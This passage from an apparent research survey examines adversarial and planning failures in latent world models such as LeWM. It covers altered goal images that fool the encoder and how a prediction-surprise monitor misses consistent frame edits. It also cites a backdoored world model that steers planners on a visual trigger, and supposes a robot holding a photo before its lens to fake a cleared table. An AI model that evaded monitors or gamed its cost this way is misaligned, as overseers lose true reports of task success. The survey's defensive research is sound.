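| Push-T | 87.0% | 32.3% | 21.3% | 18.3% | 87.7% |
| TwoRoom | 86.0% | 38.4% | 30.0% | 38.4% | 87.2% |
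| Reacher | 61.2% | 29.6% | 26.0% | 17.6% | 60.4% |
| Cube | 70.0% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 55.6% | 70.8% |

An altered photograph of the true goal was often almost as misleading as an unaltered picture of the false goal. The attack lowered success less on the cube task, even though the altered images came just as close to the false goal's embedding. In 73% of the cube problems, the cube starts within the permitted distance of the goal. On the rest, LeWM succeeded only 39% of the time without any attack, which left less room for its success rate to fall.

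Bhosikar and colleagues also found the opposite failure, in which a correct goal image doesn't match. Their own rendering of a Reacher scene drew the floor's checked pattern slightly shifted, which moved the embedding farther than a real arm movement of 23 degrees. Using this rendering as the goal, with the arm in the correct pose, cut success from 56% to 27%. Nobody designed this shift to mislead the encoder, and a user's photograph could easily differ from the training images by as much.

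SIGReg gives no protection against these changes, because it doesn't limit how far one embedding moves when its image changes slightly.

The experiments assume an attacker who knows the encoder's weights and can edit the digital image before the encoder receives it. The attacker also needs a picture of the false scene, which Bhosikar and colleagues produced with a simulator or, for Reacher, with real frames. They did not test attackers without access to the weights, or physical changes such as a pattern on the table. Access to the weights is a realistic assumption for LeWM and for any product that builds on a published encoder, because those weights are public. An attacker who can tamper with the weights before release doesn't need to compute a change for each image. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) built world models that pass ordinary checks but steer a planner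 towards a chosen action when a visual trigger appears.

### Why prediction surprise cannot cover the goal image

LeWM's only built-in monitor measures surprise, the squared distance between the embedding the predictor forecast and the one the encoder computes from the next camera image. If an attacker alters a single frame, the block seems to jump, and surprise rises at least 23-fold. At a threshold that gives false alarms on 5% of normal clips, the monitor flagged every single-frame alteration. When Bhosikar and colleagues altered all the frames consistently, the false block moved much as a real one would, and the monitor flagged only 42% to 59% of the clips.

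A monitor that measures the predictor's surprise can't detect an altered goal image, however sensitive the monitor is. The predictor forecasts the next camera frames, and the goal image isn't one of them, so there is no forecast to compare it with and its surprise is undefined. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest checking whether the goal image is consistent with the first camera frame, but they haven't tested this.

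### Agents that change what their camera sees

Suppose a household robot has to clear a table, and its cost is the distance between the embedding of its camera image and the embedding of a photograph of the cleared table. Holding a print of that photograph in front of the lens could lower the cost as much as clearing the table, and in fewer steps.

A planner would choose such a plan only if its search included the plan and its predictor correctly forecast the resulting view. In LeWM's test environments the agent can't reach the camera, so those experiments could not have shown this behaviour. Bhosikar and colleagues showed that altered camera images can mislead a planner, but an outsider computed those changes and wrote them directly into the images. A robot arm can't adjust thousands of colour values individually, but it wouldn't need to if it could put a picture in front of the lens. The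 argument therefore applies mainly to future systems that can plan over longer periods and handle many objects.

### Futures that exist only in the forecast

Planners already produce false matches without tampering. Byrnes argued that a search selects for errors in whatever scores its plans, and in *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) documented an example in LeWM. They took a failed attempt at the cube task, restored the simulator to the moment of the decision, and ran both the original plan and another candidate from the search.

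| Plan | Predicted cost | Cost of the real outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.87 | 227.16 | Failed |
| Alternative | 55.00 | 81.32 | Succeeded |

The predictor forecast that the original plan would end almost at the goal. When the encoder embedded the real outcomes, the alternative correctly had the lower cost, so the error was in the predictor.

In a second case, the encoder caused the error. One plan left the cube 10.00 cm from its goal and another left it 1.49 cm away, within the tolerance of 4 cm. Yet the first outcome had a cost of 207.37 and the second had a cost of 345.24, so even a perfect predictor would have ranked the failed plan above the successful one.

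Zeng and colleagues selected these cases from failures, so the cases don't show how common such errors are. A broader test took the outcomes of seven fixed actions from the same state and ranked pairs of outcomes by how much they differed. On the cube task, LeWM's forecasts gave the wrong ranking in 14.5% of the comparisons that the embeddings of the real outcomes ranked correctly.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a search finds a good plan and then abandons it for a bad one. They ran the cross-entropy method as usual but carried out the plan from every round, not only the last. With DINO-WM on a task with a wall and a door, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept decreasing. The plan from round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. With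 LeWM, the corresponding figure was 47% on Reacher, 16% on the cube task, 8% on Push-T and 7% in TwoRoom.

On the wall task, the predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones no better than chance. All but one of the failing plans had a predicted final embedding as close to the training data as that of a real frame. Tian and colleagues traced many of these failures to an error in the recordings, whose stored positions changed only half as much as the images showed. Further training with corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%. The validation loss had looked normal, so a developer would have had little reason to suspect the data.

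A predictor can be good at ranking ordinary plans and still fail on the plans that a search produces. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a four-legged robot in a maze. The rank correlation between predicted and real error was 0.41 for recorded action sequences, but −0.03 for sequences produced by a long gradient search. The first 10 steps of that search improved the real outcomes, but the next 80 improved only the predicted outcomes.

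Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, found similar behaviour in LeWM. They took 300 candidates from the last round of the search and picked the best 30 twice, once by predicted cost and once by the cost of the real outcome. The two sets shared 2.6 to 4.1 plans on average, depending on the task, compared with 3 expected from random choice. Candidates from the last round resemble one another, so this is a harder test than ranking varied plans. On Push-T, computing the cost from embeddings of the real outcomes raised its rank correlation with physical error from 0.19 to 0.63. On the cube task, both costs were uninformative, which fits the second case that Zeng and colleagues found.

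### Keeping the search close to familiar actions

Long searches tend to select plans whose outcomes the predictor gets wrong, so one remedy is to limit which plans the search can reach. Liu and colleagues trained a generator to propose plans like those in the recordings, refined each proposal for only five steps, and used the frozen world model to choose among them. Success in the maze rose from 67.6% to 89.1%, with about a twenty-sixth of the computation.

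*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra et al., 2026) describes a similar problem in a version of LeWM with a second level that plans intermediate goals. The upper level's search chose plans that looked good at the end but produced poor intermediate goals. Keeping the search near action sequences from the training data raised success on Push-T from 15.3% to 32.7% for goals 75 steps away. About two thirds of the problems remained unsolved, and a search that stays near familiar actions may miss a good but unusual plan.

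Limiting the size of each action is less effective. Tian and colleagues found that it reduced the share of abandoned solutions from 52% to 37% on the wall task but made no difference on the cube task, where ordinary actions combined into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

### Adversarially trained encoders

Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered to cause large errors, so that it learns to resist them. Of the methods that Feather and colleagues tried, it made matched images most recognisable to people, but a gap between people and the networks remained. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) repeated the comparison with other networks as the observers. Images that matched a late layer of an ordinarily trained network were hard for the observers to interpret, while those from adversarially trained networks were easier.

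These results come from image classifiers. Bhosikar and colleagues list adversarial training of the encoder as a possible defence for LeWM but did not test it, so its effect on their attack is unknown. Such training could also make the encoder insensitive to differences that matter. An encoder insensitive to every change of up to 8 levels would fail to register a dark obstacle on a dark floor if the two differed by less than that.

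*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) applies adversarial training to a world model by altering embeddings and actions in the direction that most increases its prediction error. This training made the planning cost smoother and the search more stable. It addresses planners that exploit the predictor, but it doesn't make an encoder robust to altered photographs.

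### Several independent encoders

An image that fools one encoder may not fool another. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of their altered images on average, but usually didn't assign the guide image's label. A system that required an image to match the goal under two encoders would probably have detected many of these changes.

An attacker who knows both encoders can try to match both at once. Even three encoders the size of LeWM's produce only 576 numbers in total, far fewer than the image's 150,528 colour values. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) gives some reason to expect that matching several encoders would be harder than matching one. Images matched to a late layer of a single network remained unrecognisable, while images matched to several networks at once could look natural and recognisable. Perhaps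 an image has to contain more of the real scene to match several networks. But the experiment did not test whether somebody could hide such a match in an ordinary photograph of something else.

The comparable defence against planning errors is to use several predictors and penalise plans for which their predictions differ. Tian and colleagues tried this with five predictors on the wall task, and success rose from 39% to 61%. However, predictors trained on the same faulty recordings can make the same mistake, which this penalty doesn't catch.

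### Checks on actions and physical states

Tian and colleagues got better results by checking whether the planned actions are consistent with the predicted embeddings. For each block of five actions, a small network estimates their sum from the predicted embeddings before and after the block, and the planner adds a penalty if the planned actions have a different sum. The network estimates only the sum because it can't recover the individual actions, since many sequences lead from one state to the same next state.

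This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76% and on the cube task from 64% to 79%, with at most 3.1% more planning time. It didn't significantly help planners that rarely abandoned good plans. A longer search weakened it on the wall task, where success dropped to 65% after 60 rounds. It also wouldn't detect an altered goal image, because the planned actions and the forecast can match perfectly while leading to the wrong goal.

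Training with physical measurements can also improve the model. Zeng and colleagues trained LeWM with several extra losses, including a physical-state loss that used the simulator's record of positions and movements. Average success over four tasks rose from 79.9% to 86.5%, and the share of wrongly ordered forecasts on the cube task fell from 14.5% to 7.7%. With the physical-state loss alone, success rose on the cube task and in TwoRoom but fell from 82.3% to 67.2% on Reacher. Zeng and colleagues did not test the model on deliberately altered images.

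A check for altered images has to use information from a source other than the image. Reading the physical state from the embedding is not enough, because Bhosikar and colleagues' probe did this and gave the false pose. JEPA-Shield's geometric check works outside the latent space but still uses the camera image, so an altered image could make it fail too. A depth sensor or a scale under the table would be harder to fool at the same time as the camera, and could also reveal a robot holding a photograph in front of its lens. But engineers would have to decide which quantities to measure.

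A sensor measures the present state, so it can't directly check a forecast. Replanning helps because each new observation replaces the old prediction. On the wall task, DINO-WM reached 88% success with a second plan and only 10 rounds of search per plan, and adding Tian and colleagues' check made almost no difference. Replanning works when a failed attempt leaves the goal within reach. If the first plan breaks a glass that the model predicted would stay intact, the next observation comes too late to prevent the damage.
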